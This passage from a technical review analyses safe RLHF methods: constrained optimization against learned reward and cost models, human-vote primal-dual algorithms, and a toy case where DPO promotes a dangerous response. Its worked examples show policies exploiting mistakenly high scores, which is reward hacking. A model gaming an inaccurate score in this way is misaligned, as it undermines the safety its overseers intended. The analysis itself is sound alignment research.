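The constant is enormous because the proof bounds the ratio of two policies' probabilities by its largest possible value, 1/p_min. Two similar language models may have ratios close to 1 for nearly every response they produce. A proof that used typical ratios might give a useful bound, but the published bound is uninformative for responses of realistic length. The theorem for networks therefore does not explain the stability observed in the Alpaca experiment.

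### Is a safe score the same as safe text?

All of these methods constrain the safety model's average score. As with the earlier certificates for language models, meeting the constraint does not help if the safety model scores harmful text as harmless. Huang and colleagues used the Safe RLHF cost model, with its sign reversed, both to set the constraint and to check whether the trained models met it. Predicted and measured safety matched closely, but this comparison cannot detect the cost model's own mistakes.

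They also asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the trained models' responses with the reference model's. At any given level of helpfulness, the one-shot method was the safest of the methods they compared. This is more independent evidence that responses became safer, but a win rate against the reference model cannot show whether a model met a numerical margin on the safety score.

Huang and colleagues prove a theorem about inaccurate scoring models. They measure each scoring model's error by the root-mean-square error in score differences between two responses sampled from the reference model. The theorem bounds the final policy's losses in the objective and in safety by constants times these errors, but the constants are unspecified and can be huge.

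Suppose the true reward of every response is 0, and the reward model scores them all correctly except one garbled text, to which it gives 5. The reference model would produce that text once in 10²⁰ attempts. Assume also that the safety constraint has slack, so λ = 0. With β = 0.1, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the relative weight of the garbled text by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the ideal policy outputs it 98% of the time.

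The reward model in this example has an error of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ by the theorem's measure. Yet the policy is about 45 nats from the reference model, which lowers the true objective by 4.5. The hidden constant would have to be more than six billion for the theorem's bound to cover that loss. A safety model can make the same kind of mistake on a rare harmful response if λ is large enough.

A real network might avoid this failure because it does not reach the ideal policy. Training on responses sampled from the reference model would almost certainly never include the garbled text. Reinforcement learning is riskier because the model samples from its own changing policy and can move step by step towards responses with mistakenly high scores. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing an inaccurate reward often worsens true performance.

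### Asking people instead of a scoring model

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list further problems with learned scores. The reward and cost models may both have the wrong form, the responses change as the policy trains, and there is no ground truth to check against. Their algorithms don't use scoring models. Instead, in every round, people judge which of two interactions is more helpful and which is more harmless, and whether a single interaction is harmless. The algorithms convert the share of votes into a difference in score, using an assumed formula for how people choose.

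Liu and colleagues treat a conversation as a reinforcement learning problem with no fixed end. For their first algorithm, they prove that the average reward shortfall and the average constraint violation over T rounds are at most of order

1/√T + A√(ln M / M) + γ^H/(1 − γ)

where M is the number of evaluators per question, H is the length of each interaction and γ is the discount factor. A measures how sensitive the conversion from votes to scores can be.

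The proof relies on the strong duality theorem of Paternain and colleagues, so it requires a complete policy class, which in practice means a table with a separate entry for every state and action. For a language model, the state includes the whole conversation so far, and there are already 10⁴⁵ possible states after ten tokens. The guarantee also applies to averages over the rounds, so it does not cover the final model.

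The algorithms would also require considerable human effort. Liu and colleagues tested them on a simulated problem with 10 states and 4 actions. With 64 evaluators and one interaction from each starting point, the first algorithm needs 5,184 answers for a single update. Increasing M from 16 to 64 improved the reward, but increasing it further to 256 made almost no difference. The constraint violation hardly depended on M.

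The bound is much more pessimistic. If scores can differ by up to 10 and people choose according to the usual logistic formula, A is about 22,000, because the size of a difference is hard to estimate from nearly unanimous votes. Bringing the middle term below 1 would then take about 11 billion evaluators per question, ignoring constants. Liu and colleagues rescaled the rewards in their simulation, which makes A much smaller.

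Liu and colleagues' second algorithm compares the current policy with a slightly altered copy and needs fewer answers per round. The algorithm learned more slowly in the simulation, and its error bound grows with the number of states and actions. They leave neural networks and realistic language-model tasks to future work.

### When DPO cannot represent the optimum

DPO is the method most directly built on the closed-form policy. One can solve the formula for the score:

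S(x, y) = β ln(π_λ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z_λ(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses. DPO therefore trains a network so that its log-probability ratios predict people's choices or, in the one-shot method, choices simulated from the combined score. With enough pairs and a class that covers all policies, the result is π_λ.

If the network cannot represent π_λ, the outcome depends on the training method. Maximizing the Lagrangian exactly would give the network with the smallest KL(π_θ ‖ π_λ). DPO instead fits the preference pairs in its data as closely as it can, so its result depends on which responses those pairs contain.

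Suppose there are three responses to a risky question. Response A is a plain answer and scores 0. Response B adds one warning and scores 1. Response C gives two warnings but then dangerous instructions, and scores −1. The reference model gives each response a probability of 1/3, and β is 1. The network has only one adjustable weight, θ. Each warning in a response multiplies its probability by e^θ before normalization, so B's is multiplied by e^θ and C's by e^(2θ).

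| Training method | θ | Share of C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 33% | 0 |
| DPO on pairs of A and B only | 1 | 67% | −0.42 |
| DPO on all pairs equally | −0.43 | 21% | 0.11 |
| Exact maximization with this network | −0.33 | 23% | 0.09 |
| Ideal policy | none | 9% | 0.58 |

With pairs of A and B only, DPO predicts every preference in its data perfectly and still doubles the share of dangerous responses. More data of the same kind would not help. With all pairs, it does about as well as exact maximization. (The latter has a slightly lower average score because it also counts the divergence from the reference model.)

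Milder versions of this problem may occur in practice. Developers often run DPO on a fixed set of responses and may adjust only a small share of the weights. One version of Huang and colleagues' method uses no scoring models. It first trains one model for helpfulness and another for safety with DPO, then infers the scores from those models' log-probability ratios. In the GPT-4 Turbo comparisons, this version did slightly worse than the one with scoring models. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to imperfect training of the first two models, whose log-probabilities were inaccurate measures of helpfulness and safety.

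However, a language model has billions of weights and can easily learn to treat a warning differently from dangerous instructions. The safety improvements in the eight Alpaca models were close to those predicted from the ideal policy, which would be unlikely if DPO had gone badly wrong. That evidence covers one constraint, one model size and an average score, and quite different policies can have the same average. It suggests that the problem was small in that experiment, but it doesn't show that using a large network prevents the problem.

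Developers can also look for the problem by sampling from the trained model, because it will often produce the responses that DPO wrongly promoted. In the example, 67% of samples would be C. If people compared pairs of these samples and the developer reran DPO on those comparisons with the same reference model, θ would change from 1 to −0.94 and the share of C would fall to 10%.
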